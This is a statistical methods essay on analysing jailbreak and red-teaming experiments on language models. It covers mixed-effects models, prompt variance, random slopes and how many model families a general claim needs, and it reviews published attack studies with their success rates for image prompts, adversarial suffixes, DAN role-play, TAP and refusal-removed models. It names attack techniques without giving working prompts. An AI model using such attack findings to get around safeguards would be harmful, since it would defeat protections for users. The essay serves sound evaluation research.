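Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, fitted a mixed-effects model with random intercepts to data from an attack study similar in design to their later comparison of English and Spanish prompts. A team of 26 red teamers wrote 363 prompts with images and a text-only version of each. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus each received all 726 prompts, which gave 2,904 responses, and 17 people rated how harmful the responses were.

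The logistic model has fixed terms for the four models, for text-only against image versions and for the interaction between them. It also has fixed terms for the attack strategy, the type of harm and the way the prompt used its image. Prompts and participants have random intercepts. These are some of its estimates, in log-odds:

| Term | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −4.45 | 0.45 |
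| Pixtral 12B | 4.67 | 0.07 |
| Text-only | 2.39 | 0.07 |
| Text-only × Pixtral 12B | −2.21 | 0.09 |
| Text-only × Qwen VL Plus | −3.39 | 0.09 |
| Role-play | 1.43 | 0.41 |
| Prompt intercept (variance) | 3.67 | |
| Participant intercept (variance) | 0.43 | |

The intercept is the log-odds of a successful attack in the baseline case, GPT-4o given an image prompt that spreads disinformation by adding noise. Its value of −4.45 corresponds to a success rate of 1.2% for a prompt of average difficulty.

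Because the predictors are coded 0 and 1, the coefficient of 2.39 for text-only prompts is their advantage on GPT-4o alone. Adding the interaction terms gives 1.16 on Claude, 0.18 on Pixtral and −1.00 on Qwen, where the image versions did better. The average over the four models is about 0.7, an odds ratio of about 2. However, the paper's summary of results describes the 2.39, an odds ratio of about 11, as the overall advantage of text-only prompts.

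The standard errors show what the shared prompts achieve. The comparisons between models, which all received the same prompts, have standard errors below 0.1. The comparisons between strategies are much less precise, because each prompt used only one strategy. There were 33 pairs of prompts with noise and 127 with role-play. If the two versions of a prompt share an intercept, prompt difficulty alone gives a standard error of

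√[3.67 × (1/33 + 1/127)] = 0.37,

close to the reported 0.41. More ratings would hardly reduce it. More prompts would.

These standard errors are probably too small, though, for the same reason as in the later study of English and Spanish prompts. The fit statistics imply that the regression had about 47,500 rows, which matches the number of individual ratings (47,408) rather than the number of responses (2,904). Each response therefore appears about 16 times without a random intercept of its own, and in the worst case the standard errors for the language models should be four times as large. Pixtral's standard error would still be very small compared with its effect. But on image prompts Claude differed from GPT-4o by only −0.28, with a reported standard error of 0.08, and if that error were four times as large, the difference could easily be due to chance.

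### What share of the variation lies between prompts?

The prompt variance of 3.67 corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.92 in log-odds. If a prompt of average difficulty succeeds 10% of the time, a prompt one standard deviation easier succeeds 43% of the time, and a prompt one standard deviation harder succeeds 1.6% of the time.

To express this as a share, one needs a variance for the randomness that remains once the prompt and the participant are known. A logistic model is equivalent to giving each trial a hidden continuous score and counting a success whenever the score is above zero. The random part of that score follows a logistic distribution, which has a variance of π²/3, or 3.29. The total is 3.67 + 0.43 + 3.29 = 7.39:

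| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 3.67 | 50% |
| Participants | 0.43 | 6% |
| Logistic residual | 3.29 | 45% |

Differences between prompts accounted for about half of the latent variation left after adjusting for the model, the strategy and the other fixed effects. Differences in strictness between raters contributed little, so adding raters would have helped less than adding prompts.

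The 50% is also the correlation between the hidden scores behind two people's ratings of the same prompt. It should not go into the design effect formula for repeated responses, because that formula uses the correlation between the 0/1 outcomes, which is usually lower.

Estimated variance shares also depend on the method. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which analyses AI agent leaderboards, finds that linear models applied to pass/fail results assign too little variance to tasks and models and too much to residual noise. A nonparametric method attributed 40% to 57% of the variation to interactions between tasks and models, while a Bayesian logistic model attributed 1% to 11%. On several benchmarks, the Bayesian interval for the variance between models reached zero, so the data were consistent with no real differences between the models. A variance share reported without an interval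 is therefore only a rough indication.

### Typical prompts and averages over prompts

The fixed effects of a mixed logistic model describe attack success on a prompt of average difficulty, not the average success over prompts that an attack success rate measures.

Suppose half of the prompts succeed 1% of the time as plain requests and the other half succeed 50% of the time, and the template multiplies the odds of success by 9 on every prompt. The rates rise to 8.3% and 90%, so the average rises from 25.5% to 49.2%, an odds ratio of only 2.8. In log-odds, the averaged effect is much smaller than the effect on each prompt because the logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Both odds ratios are correct, and more data would not make them agree.

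If the random intercepts have a total variance of σ², a good approximation is

averaged log-odds ≈ typical log-odds / √(1 + 0.346σ²).

For Van Doren and Ford's model, σ² is 3.67 + 0.43 = 4.10, and the divisor is 1.56. On GPT-4o, the typical log-odds are −3.84 for image prompts and −1.44 for text-only ones, or success rates of 2.1% and 19.1%. Dividing both by 1.56 gives averaged rates of 8% and 28%. The observed rates were 8% and 30%. Averaging the two versions for each model gives:

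| Model | Typical prompt | Converted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 18% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 2.8% | 10% | 11% |
| Pixtral 12B | 71.5% | 64% | 62% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 30.9% | 38% | 39% |

Attacks succeeded against Claude on 11% of these prompts, but a reader who mistook the first column for attack success rates would conclude that the figure was 3%.

Effects convert in the same way. The text-only advantage on GPT-4o is 2.39 in log-odds, an odds ratio of 11 for a typical prompt. Dividing 2.39 by 1.56 gives 1.54, an odds ratio of 4.7, which is close to the 4.9 calculated from the observed rates. An odds ratio from a mixed model therefore can't be compared with one calculated from another study's raw rates. Odds ratios from two mixed models are also hard to compare if prompt difficulty varies more in one study than in the other.

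The averaged effect is the one to report in most attack studies, because expected harm depends on the average. The team can calculate it without the approximation by using the software to predict each prompt's success probability in every cell, then averaging the predictions. This also gives the template's effect in percentage points.

### A model with a million rows

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used random intercepts to study what predicts whether a suffix optimised for one harmful request also works on another. For each of four open-weight models, they generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests and tested every suffix on the other 99 requests, giving 100 × 100 × 99 = 990,000 outcomes per model.

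Each outcome shares its target request with 9,899 others and its suffix with 98 others, and the 100 suffixes made for one source request tend to resemble each other. Ball and colleagues therefore included a random intercept for the target request, crossed with one for the suffix nested within its source request.

One predictor was how similar two requests are in meaning. Its effect was positive and significant at the 0.1% level in all eight analyses, which used two measures of similarity on each of the four models. On Vicuna, however, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity raised the odds of success by only 6%.

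The researchers measured the size of the effect with two versions of R², the share of variation that a model explains. The marginal R² counts only the fixed effects, and the conditional R² also counts the random intercepts. Similarity had its largest coefficient, 0.651, on Qwen. The predictor has a variance of 1, so it contributes 0.651² = 0.42 to the hidden score's variance. The reported conditional R² of 0.627 implies a total variance of 3.29/(1 − 0.627) = 8.8. The marginal R² is then 0.42/8.8, or 0.048, as reported. Across all eight analyses, the marginal R² ranged from 0.000 to 0.048 and the conditional R² from 0.608 to 0.785, so the particular request and suffix explained far more of the variation than the similarity between requests did.

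Similarity is a property of a pair of requests, and there are only 9,900 pairs. The model has no random intercept for the pair, so it treats the 100 suffixes tested on each pair as independent evidence about similarity. Its standard errors are therefore probably too small. That could affect the significance tests, but Ball and colleagues base their conclusion on the size of the effect, which was small.

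### When a cell has no successes

Suppose none of D1's 200 plain requests succeed, while 60 of its template requests do. If p is the success probability for plain requests, the likelihood of the plain results is (1 − p)^200, which keeps rising as p approaches zero. A probability of zero corresponds to log-odds of minus infinity, so no finite coefficient fits best. Statisticians call this separation, and it also happens when every trial in a cell succeeds.

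Software usually stops at a finite estimate and may print a coefficient of −18 with a standard error in the thousands. The P value calculated from these numbers is close to 1, even though McNemar's test on 60 discordant prompts against 0 would clearly show that the template works on D1. A single infinite effect also makes β infinite, because with the coding used above, β is the average of the template's effects on all twelve variants.

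One remedy is penalised likelihood, such as David Firth's 1993 method, which subtracts from the log-likelihood a penalty that grows as coefficients become extreme. For a single cell, this amounts to the common fix of adding half a success and half a failure, so D1's estimate becomes 0.5/201, or 0.25%.

Another option is a weakly informative prior, which gives little probability to absurd values but leaves plausible ones open. A normal prior for a cell's log-odds with mean −2 and standard deviation 1.5 puts 95% of its probability between success rates of 0.7% and 72%. After 200 failures and no successes, the most probable log-odds value is about −5.0, or a success rate of 0.7%. Random intercepts for variants work like a prior that the model estimates from the other variants, so they also keep a variant's own level finite, but they don't help if the interaction terms remain fixed effects.

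The estimates of 0.25% and 0.7% are nearly the same in percentage points, but they differ by about one unit in log-odds. The team should therefore report any log-odds interaction that involves this cell under at least two remedies. Dropping D1 would be worse, because it would exclude one of the safest variants for being safe.

### HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a software package that the UK AI Security Institute built for models of this kind. The package is designed for evaluations with several nested levels, such as repeats within questions, questions within subject areas and subject areas within models, and it estimates all the levels together with Bayesian methods. The researchers recommend it especially for small datasets, with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, and demonstrate it on capability tests.

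In the first demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated success rates of 47% (44% to 49%) on coding and 84% (83% to 85%) on reasoning. Pooling all the answers would give an overall rate of about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning, while HiBayES put the overall level midway between the two areas. Weighting the areas equally is sensible, but averaging the two rates by hand gives the same midpoint. Luettgau and colleagues also criticise the paired t-test for needing equal numbers of questions in both areas. But coding questions don't form pairs with reasoning questions, so researchers would ordinarily use an unpaired test, which has no such requirement.

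The second demonstration compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. HiBayES found differences similar to those from ordinary t-tests. On DS-1000, a coding test, the intervals were 34% to 40% for one model and 47% to 53% for the other. With hundreds or thousands of questions per benchmark, partial pooling changes the estimates little.

The third is closest to an attack study with repeats. Four models attempted 165 agent tasks from a benchmark called GAIA at different levels of reasoning effort, about ten times per task, for a total of 11,650 observations. Most tasks succeeded every time or never. Luettgau and colleagues therefore used a beta-binomial model, which draws each task's success probability θ from

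Beta(pφ, (1 − p)φ),

where p is the probability that the logistic part of the model predicts. The parameter φ controls how much the tasks differ from that prediction. The correlation between two attempts at the same task is 1/(1 + φ), so φ = 1 gives the r of 0.5 used earlier for repeated responses, and a smaller φ pushes more tasks towards 0% or 100%. The beta-binomial model predicted the data better than an ordinary binomial one, and more reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty but didn't help o1 on hard tasks. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* found the same kind of improvement on two other benchmarks. There the ranking of the agents hardly changed, but standard methods substantially understated the uncertainty.

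Jailbreak results probably need this extension as well, because most of the requests in Larsen's study received the same label every time.

Copying HiBayES's default choices can give misleading estimates. The published models give the overall log-odds a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which puts 95% of its probability between success rates of 12% and 88%. That range is reasonable for a benchmark of moderate difficulty but much too high for a well-defended model. If this prior were applied directly to D1's plain requests, 0 successes in 200 would give an estimate of 2.0%, which is above the upper limit of the Wilson interval.

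The priors for the differences are tighter still. In the first two demonstrations, the standard deviation between models or subject areas has a half-normal prior with scale 0.1, so the prior probability that it exceeds 0.2 is only 5%. The rates of 47% and 84% are 1.8 apart in log-odds, and overcoming that prior took thousands of questions. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate for D3, which had 12 successes in 20 trials, would be 31%, compared with 46% earlier. Luettgau and colleagues do recommend simulating data from the priors before the analysis, which would reveal the problem.

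The team's rule for comparing two models, which counts them as equivalent when one interval lies entirely inside the other, also needs changing. For example, 3 successes in 10 trials give an interval of about 11% to 61%, which contains the whole interval for A1's 60 successes in 200, yet the two models could easily differ by 20 points. A more direct test is to calculate how much of the posterior distribution of the difference lies within a margin that the team considers negligible.

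### Hierarchical models against the bootstrap

A comparison from 2026, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, tested four methods on question-and-answer benchmarks and an agent benchmark:

- ordinary confidence intervals, which ignore the grouping
- a bootstrap that resamples single items
- a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups
- hierarchical Bayesian models like those in HiBayES

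The two methods that ignore the grouping gave biased performance estimates and could produce apparent differences between models that weren't real. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the grouping, but its estimates changed substantially with the amount of data. On the agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effects of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

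Stability matters less than accuracy. If a method pulls estimates towards a common value, they will vary less from one dataset to another whether or not that value is right, and a very strong prior would make them vary least. Nobody knows the true effects on real benchmarks, so a simulation with known effects, like those Bowyer and colleagues ran for simpler designs, would be a better test.

The comparison is probably not independent either. Its models are part of the HiBayES package, and the programme of the 2026 ICML workshop *Statistical Frameworks for Uncertainty in Agentic Systems* lists a contribution by the five HiBayES researchers.

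In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray apply a hierarchical model to tests of resistance to attacks. The model groups prompts by similarity of meaning and estimates the groups and the success rates together, which reduced the average error by 4% to 73%. This wide range suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the dataset. The model could help a team that suspects some of its 200 prompts are rewordings of each other but hasn't sorted them.

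### When a simpler analysis is enough

In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) relied on paired tests for their main results. They attacked five models that accept images, using the same 313 harmful requests in every condition and changing only the image. For the main comparisons, they collected three responses per request, averaged them and ran a permutation test on the paired differences. They also used bootstrap intervals and McNemar tests corrected for multiple comparisons. Five tests remained significant after a correction across the whole study.

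In the clearest result, swapping images between requests so that they no longer matched lowered the success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B by 11.9 points, with a P value of 0.01%. Chen and colleagues say that they chose the three-response procedure after seeing results from single responses, so it was not an independent plan. They also estimate that judges can disagree by about 10 points, which threatens an 11.9-point effect more than the choice between a permutation test and a mixed model does.

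Paired tests suited that design because every request appeared in every cell. Unlike a mixed model, they don't require prompt difficulty to follow a normal distribution. The result is in percentage points, is already averaged over prompts, and stays finite when a cell has no successes.

For two variants with one response per prompt, the logistic approach uses the same information as McNemar's test. With a separate level for every prompt, the odds ratio between A2 and B2 is the ratio of their discordant counts, 30/14 = 2.1. Their raw success rates of 40% and 32% give an odds ratio of 1.4. The two odds ratios differ, again, because 2.1 is the effect at a given prompt and 1.4 is the effect averaged over prompts.

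Clustered standard errors are another simple choice when the grouping is only a nuisance. According to Girard's *Multilevel Modeling*, they need about 40 or more clusters to be accurate, so 200 prompts are enough but four families are too few. Small corrections help when the number of clusters is moderate. In simulations for *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on data analysis, 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true rate 91% of the time with 12 clusters and 92% with 15. Intervals from clustered standard errors and a t distribution contained it 93% to 95% of the time.

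Resampling still fails in a cell where every outcome is the same. For a cell with 20 correct results out of 20, *DMAIC-Bench* reports the count and an exact lower limit of 86% instead of a bootstrap interval. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) proposes adding an invented cluster to the data before resampling, which acts as a weak prior.

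Simple methods are also harder to get wrong. A Bayesian mixed model requires priors, a simulation-based fit and several checks that the fit has converged, and omitting a random intercept can make its standard errors several times too small without any warning. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces a statistics package for AI evaluations, uses non-Bayesian methods, although one of its recommendations favours a Bayesian interval. It argues that choosing between Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods matters less than the common practice of reporting no uncertainty.

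Mixed models are worth the effort when the data are uneven or have several kinds of grouping, as in Van Doren and Ford's study, where both prompts and raters varied. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends Bayesian or nonparametric methods when data are sparse, and mixed models that give only point estimates when data are plentiful. If all 24 cells of the running example are complete, the team can use paired differences in percentage points for its main results and fit the mixed model to learn how much the prompts differ. If D3 stops after 20 trials, the paired comparison can use only those 20 prompts, and partial pooling becomes much more valuable.

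## How many model families does a general claim need?

Suppose all 24 cells of the running example are complete, and the template raises the attack success rate by 1 point in family A, 7 in B, 12 in C and 20 in D, averaged over each family's three variants. The average gain is 10 points. The team could claim that the template made these four families easier to attack, or that it makes model families in general easier to attack. The estimate is 10 points either way, but the second claim is much less certain.

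For the claim about these four families, the families are fixed and only the prompts and responses are a sample. If the change on a single prompt has a variance of 0.2 within each family, then with 200 prompts the standard error is 3.2 points for each family's gain and 1.6 points for the average of the four. The confidence interval for the average runs from about 7 to 13 points.

For the general claim, each family is one observation, so the sample has four: 1, 7, 12 and 20 points. Their standard deviation is 8.0 points, so the average has a standard error of 8.0/√4 = 4.0. With so few observations, the normal distribution's multiplier of 1.96 is too small, and the t distribution gives 3.18 instead. The 95% interval runs from −3 to 23 points, and P is about 9%.

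*Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a cat-food test in which seven cats ate 56 meals between them. Those meals are weaker evidence about cats in general than 56 meals eaten by 56 different cats would be.

### More trials or more families

Let τ be the standard deviation of the template's true effect between families, F the number of families, n the number of prompts tried in each, and σ² the variance of the change on one prompt. The variance of the average effect is

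τ²/F + σ²/(F · n).

Adding prompts shrinks only the second term. If τ is 8 points and σ² is 0.2, four families with 200 prompts each give a standard error of 4.3 points. Using 2,000 prompts per family lowers it to 4.0, while testing eight families with 200 prompts each lowers it to 3.0.

The table is for an assumed true average effect of 10 points and unlimited trials, so only the choice of families adds error. The expected t is 10 divided by the standard error.

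| Families | Standard error | Expected t | Critical t | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 points | 2.2 | 4.30 | 24% |
| 4 | 4.0 points | 2.5 | 3.18 | 41% |
| 6 | 3.3 points | 3.1 | 2.57 | 69% |
| 8 | 2.8 points | 3.5 | 2.36 | 86% |

With four families, a study would usually miss this effect even if it measured every variant perfectly. Doubling the number of families makes the effect easier to detect because it lowers both the standard error and the critical value.

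The formula assumes that prompts affect each family separately. If every family receives the same prompts and the template works better on some prompts in every family, the variance has a third term, ω²/n, where ω² is the variance of the prompt effect that all families share. Adding families doesn't reduce this term, but it is usually small with 200 prompts.

Extra variants from the same family don't help much either. Suppose variants within a family also differ in the template's effect, with a standard deviation of 6 points. Four families with three variants each give a standard error of √(64/4 + 36/12) = 4.4 points, before any sampling error. Twelve families with one variant each give √(100/12) = 2.9 points for the same number of trials. The second design is better for a claim about families, but it gives less information about how variants within a family differ.

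A template can raise attack success on average and still lower it in some families. If the effects are normally distributed across families with an average of 10 points and a standard deviation of 8, the template lowers success in about 11% of them. A 95% prediction interval for the effect in a fifth family, based only on the team's four observations, runs from about −19 to 39 points.

A general claim also needs to specify which families it covers. If it covers only ten existing families and the team tests four of them at random, the between-family part of the estimate's variance is multiplied by 1 − 4/10, or 0.6, because the team has already seen part of the population. Testing all ten removes that part. A claim about unreleased families gets no such reduction, and nobody can draw a random sample of them.

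### Random slopes

Random intercepts let the families' baselines differ but not the template's effect, so they can't account for the spread between 1 and 20 points. Random slopes let the effect differ too:

log[p/(1 − p)] = μ + F_f + V_v + u_i + (β + B_f + W_v + b_i) · x.

The first four terms are the overall level and the random intercepts for family, variant and prompt. B_f is how much the template's effect in family f differs from the average effect β, and W_v and b_i are the corresponding differences for variants and prompts. Each has its own normal distribution, and the standard deviation of B_f is τ measured in log-odds. The standard error of β now includes the variation between families.

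Leaving out the family slope can produce a false general claim. If the true average effect is zero and τ is 8 points, an analysis without the slope would use a standard error of 1.6 points when the real one is 4.3. It would give a significant result in about 47% of experiments. With 2,000 prompts per family, that would rise to about 81%, because more prompts make the wrong standard error smaller.

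Barr and colleagues found similar error rates in simulated experiments where people respond to a set of items under two conditions. The effect of condition averaged zero but varied across people and items. Models with only random intercepts produced a significant effect in 44% of datasets with 12 items and 50% with 24, compared with about 6% for models that included all the random slopes.

Tests of interactions have the same problem. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, simulated 24 units in two groups and tested whether a treatment affected the groups differently. Without a random slope for the treatment, the false positive rate rose from 17% to 27% to 40% as repeats per condition went from 4 to 8 to 16. With the slope, it stayed at 6%. A team testing whether the template works better on open-weight families than on closed ones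 has this design, with families as the units.

### How many slopes to include

Barr and colleagues recommend the maximal model, which contains every random slope the design allows. In the running example, prompts, variants and families all appear under both attack conditions, so each gets a random slope for the template. The maximal model also estimates correlations between intercepts and slopes, such as whether families with high baseline rates gain less from the template.

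Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, object that the maximal model reduces power. They simulated an experiment with 50 people and 20 items in which the true effect was the same for everyone. The maximal model detected the effect 36% of the time, and a model with only random intercepts detected it 46% of the time. When there was no effect, the maximal model's false positive rate was 3% instead of the intended 5%. They propose starting from the maximal model and removing slopes that the data don't support, using a lenient test threshold of 20%. In their simulations, this kept the false positive rate close to the maximal model's and increased power when the slopes varied little.

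Barr and colleagues had already argued against such selection, on the grounds that a test may discard a slope only because the sample is too small to detect it. They also found that the safer selection methods gained little power. Researchers still disagree, and *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*, a study of accented speech, describes two camps.

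For a general claim about model families, Barr's side has the better argument, and the family slope should stay in the model whether or not a test finds that the template's effect differs between families. Suppose τ is 4 points and the team has four families with 200 prompts each. The test would miss the variation about 38% of the time at the lenient 20% threshold and 61% of the time at the usual 5% threshold. Yet leaving the slope out would raise the false-positive rate for the average effect to about 22%.

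Prompt slopes are a better candidate for selection, because with 200 prompts there is a fair chance of detecting whether the slopes vary. If the model fails to converge, analysts can drop the correlations first. In simulations by Barr and colleagues, models without correlations performed almost as well as maximal ones.

### Estimating a variance from four families

The general claim depends on τ, and four families give a very imprecise estimate of it because a variance estimated from *F* observations has only *F* − 1 degrees of freedom. If four normally distributed effects have a standard deviation of 8 points, the 95% interval for τ runs from 4.5 to 30 points. With eight families and the same standard deviation, it runs from 5.3 to 16 points.

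Software may even report that τ is zero. Sampling error adds to the variance of the observed family effects, so the software in effect subtracts its expected contribution. If that contribution exceeds the observed variance, the estimate is zero. With four families, 200 prompts each and a true τ of 4 points, this happens in about a third of experiments under maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method. *Estimating Random Effects via Adjustment for Density Maximization* (2011) notes that such zeros are not rare and proposes adjusting the likelihood so that its peak lies above zero.

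When the estimated variance of the family slopes is zero, the random-slope model becomes the same as the model without family slopes. The standard error drops to 1.6 points, and the program gives all four families the same effect. A reader who sees that the model includes a random slope would wrongly assume that the analysis had allowed for differences between families.

A logistic model can also give an infinite variance estimate if the template always succeeds in one family and never in another. *Maximum softly-penalized likelihood for mixed effects logistic regression* (2022) proposes a penalty that keeps the estimate away from both zero and infinity, and compares this penalty with a software package that puts a prior on the variance.

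The simplest correction is to calculate one effect per family and run an ordinary t-test on those effects, as in the first example. This uses F − 1 degrees of freedom and doesn't need a separate estimate of τ. For linear mixed models, the Satterthwaite and Kenward-Roger methods make similar corrections and can handle uneven data. A sign test needs fewer assumptions, since it only counts the families in which success went up. If increases and decreases are equally likely, all four families move in the same direction 12.5% of the time. P can fall below 5% only with at least six families.

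A Bayesian prior on τ prevents an estimate of exactly zero, but with only four families the prior strongly influences the estimate. Near a success rate of 30%, a spread of 8 points is about 0.38 in log-odds, and the tight prior in HiBayES would practically rule out a spread that large. A half-normal prior with scale 0.5 allows a more plausible range, with 95% of its probability below about 1. The team should report the result under at least two priors.

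The last option is to treat families as fixed and claim nothing beyond them. A common rule in ecology is to treat groups as random only when there are at least five. Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, simulated datasets with fewer groups and found that this had little influence on the estimates of the fixed effects or their uncertainty, at least in the case he examined. That is reassuring when the grouping is a nuisance, but less so when the effect itself varies between groups, because its standard error then depends directly on τ. *Fixed or random?* (Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler, 2022) describes the choice for small numbers of groups as still debated. For the running example, the safest choice is to treat the families as fixed and limit the claim to the four named families.

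### Families that share an origin

All these calculations treat families as independent, but developers train on much of the same web text, build on each other's released models, and use one model's outputs to train another (distillation). Vicuna, for example, is a fine-tune of Meta's Llama. If two "families" inherited the same weakness, the template may succeed on both because of it.

Suppose that a team tests eight families, but four of them descend from one base model and four from another. If the template's effects have a correlation of 0.5 within each group and none between the groups, the average of the eight has a variance of

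τ²/2 × (1 + 3 × 0.5)/4 = 0.31τ².

The variance would be τ²/8 if the families were independent, so these eight are equivalent to about 3.2 independent families. The t-test doesn't reveal the problem, because related families also resemble each other more, which makes the observed spread too small. The reported standard error would be a little over half of what it should be.

Models with shared origins don't always produce similar results. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) describes Vicuna as notably easier to break than the Llama 2 models. But models with different baseline rates can still respond similarly to a template, and the correlation that matters here is between the template's effects on each model. Few developers publish enough about their training data for anyone to calculate that correlation. A team can at least record each model's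 base and known teacher models, and check whether the conclusion holds when it counts related families as one.

### Three families and 210 evaluations

Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, asked whether models trained to reason at length before answering are easier to attack. They took one reasoning and one non-reasoning model from each of three families and ran 35 probes (sets of attack prompts) on all six, giving 210 combinations of model and probe. The average attack success rate was 42.5% for the reasoning models and 45.5% for the non-reasoning models, and they concluded that reasoning models are slightly more robust on average.

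For a claim about reasoning models in general, the sample is three differences, one per family: −4.2 points for DeepSeek, +0.3 for Qwen and −5.1 for Llama. Their average is −3.0, with a 95% interval from −10 to 4 points and a P value of about 21%. Running 350 probes instead of 35 would still leave only three families.

The differences within families are much larger for particular attacks. For TAP, an automated method that searches through many versions of a jailbreak, the success rate was higher on the reasoning model by 77.8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 40.8 for Qwen, but lower by 22.2 for Llama. Krishna and colleagues report the average increase of 32 points and note that two families caused it. The published rates are all multiples of 1/27, so each probably comes from 27 responses. A rise from 1 success in 27 to 22 in 27 is strong evidence that this set of TAP prompts worked better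 on DeepSeek-R1 than on DeepSeek-V3. But it tells us little about reasoning models in general, because the interval for the average difference across families is more than 100 points wide.

The mix of attacks even affects which model in a family is more vulnerable. Seventeen of the 35 probes use the same "Do Anything Now" role-play jailbreak, so they dominate the overall rates. If the seven attack categories had equal weight, the reasoning model would be 8.5 points more vulnerable for DeepSeek, 7.3 points more vulnerable for Qwen, and 14.0 points less vulnerable for Llama. Averaged across the three families, reasoning models would be 0.6 points more vulnerable.

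The pairs are also imperfectly matched. The Llama comparison sets a 49-billion-parameter model modified by NVIDIA against Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, and the Qwen comparison uses a coding model as the non-reasoning version. The study supports claims about six named models on these probes, and it is good evidence that the differences vary by attack and family.

### Claims that need few families

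A single counterexample can disprove some general claims, such as the claim that larger models are always harder to attack. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) covers ten sizes of Pythia, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion. Most of the tests used versions fine-tuned to classify text, and an attack succeeded if an added suffix changed a correct answer to a wrong one. When Pythia models classified film reviews, the success rate fell from almost 100% on the smallest to under 20% on the largest, but when they classified spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

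That is enough to reject the claim that larger models are always more robust. Howe and colleagues trained most classifiers with at least three random seeds, so one unlucky training run probably doesn't explain the result. But two families are too few to estimate the average effect of size across families well, because the critical t is 12.7 and two families agree on a direction half the time by chance. Qwen2.5 also showed smaller differences between sizes than Pythia did. Howe and colleagues suspect this is partly because larger models generated much of Qwen2.5's training data. If so, the sizes within a family are not independent.

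A study may also need only one family because its claim isn't about families. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tested whether their auditing tool could distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. They used three sizes of Qwen3.5, each in its ordinary form and as an "abliterated" copy with its refusal behaviour removed. They ran each version through eight Norwegian scenarios ten times. With the largest local model as auditor and judge, a randomly chosen safe run scored better than a randomly chosen unsafe one at least 98% of the time at every size.

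The result shows that the tool responds to a large, deliberate change in these models. But three sizes of one family provide no estimate of τ. The local auditors and judges were Qwen3.5 models too, so the tool might work less well on other families. Gautam and colleagues limit their claims to a fixed set of scenarios, auditor, judge and settings, and acknowledge that the study covers few model families.

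They then compared Borealis with Gemma 3 at four sizes on 36 scenarios. Borealis scored higher by 0.8, 14.2, 7.0 and 6.0 points on a 100-point safety scale, though the 0.8-point gap was within the variation between reruns. This supports choosing Borealis over Gemma 3 on this test at the three larger sizes, but the four results are repeated measurements of one comparison between two families.

### Predicting a new family

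Panfilov and colleagues tested over 500 combinations of an attacking model and a target model on 50 harmful requests. The combinations came from only 27 models, 22 of which served as attackers, so the results are far from independent. Models with higher MMLU-Pro scores were better attackers and, in most cases, harder targets. The ranking of these attackers is well supported because they faced the same targets.

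The general claim depends on five main families, three of which trace back to Meta: Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Panfilov and colleagues also excluded the three earliest Llama models from the overall trend for targets, because they were much more robust than their capability would predict. Heavy safety training may explain their robustness, but for a claim about families in general, a family that doesn't fit is evidence of a large τ. The reported R² of 0.80 describes only the remaining models. Panfilov and colleagues focus on trends within targets and families and urge caution in comparing families.

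The study fitted a curve to each family, relating attack success to the capability gap between attacker and target, and then ran a test that most studies lack by checking the curves against closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI that were left out of the fit. The Qwen2.5 curve predicted their results closely. This is better evidence of generalisation than another thousand attacker-target pairs from the original families would be. It still somewhat overstates how well the curves generalise, because the Qwen2.5 curve was the best of several, and the Llama 3 curve was far from it. A stricter test would choose the curve before looking at the new families, or leave out each family in turn and predict it from the others.

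## How is a whole study planned when no single formula fits?

Suppose the team accepts that four families can't support a claim about model families in general, and plans a study of its twelve named variants. It still has to decide whether 200 prompts are enough, how many interactions to test and when to stop. Each earlier formula covers one effect in a simple design, but a real study usually tests several effects on shared prompts, often with a mixed model that has no simple formula for power.

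### What the running example can detect

With success rates near 30%, one trial has a variance of 0.21. The template's estimated effect on one variant is the difference between two cells of 200 trials, so its variance is v = 2 × 0.21/200 = 0.0021 and its standard error is 4.6 points. The other variances are multiples of v, and the minimum detectable effect is always 2.80 standard errors:

| Quantity | Variance if trials are independent | Detectable, independent trials | Detectable, shared prompts |
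|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect on the twelve variants | v/12 | 3.7 points | 5.5 points |
| Effect on one variant | v | 12.8 points | 10.7 points |
| One variant's deviation from the average | 11v/12 | 12.3 points | 9.2 points |
| Difference between two variants' effects | 2v | 18.1 points | 13.6 points |

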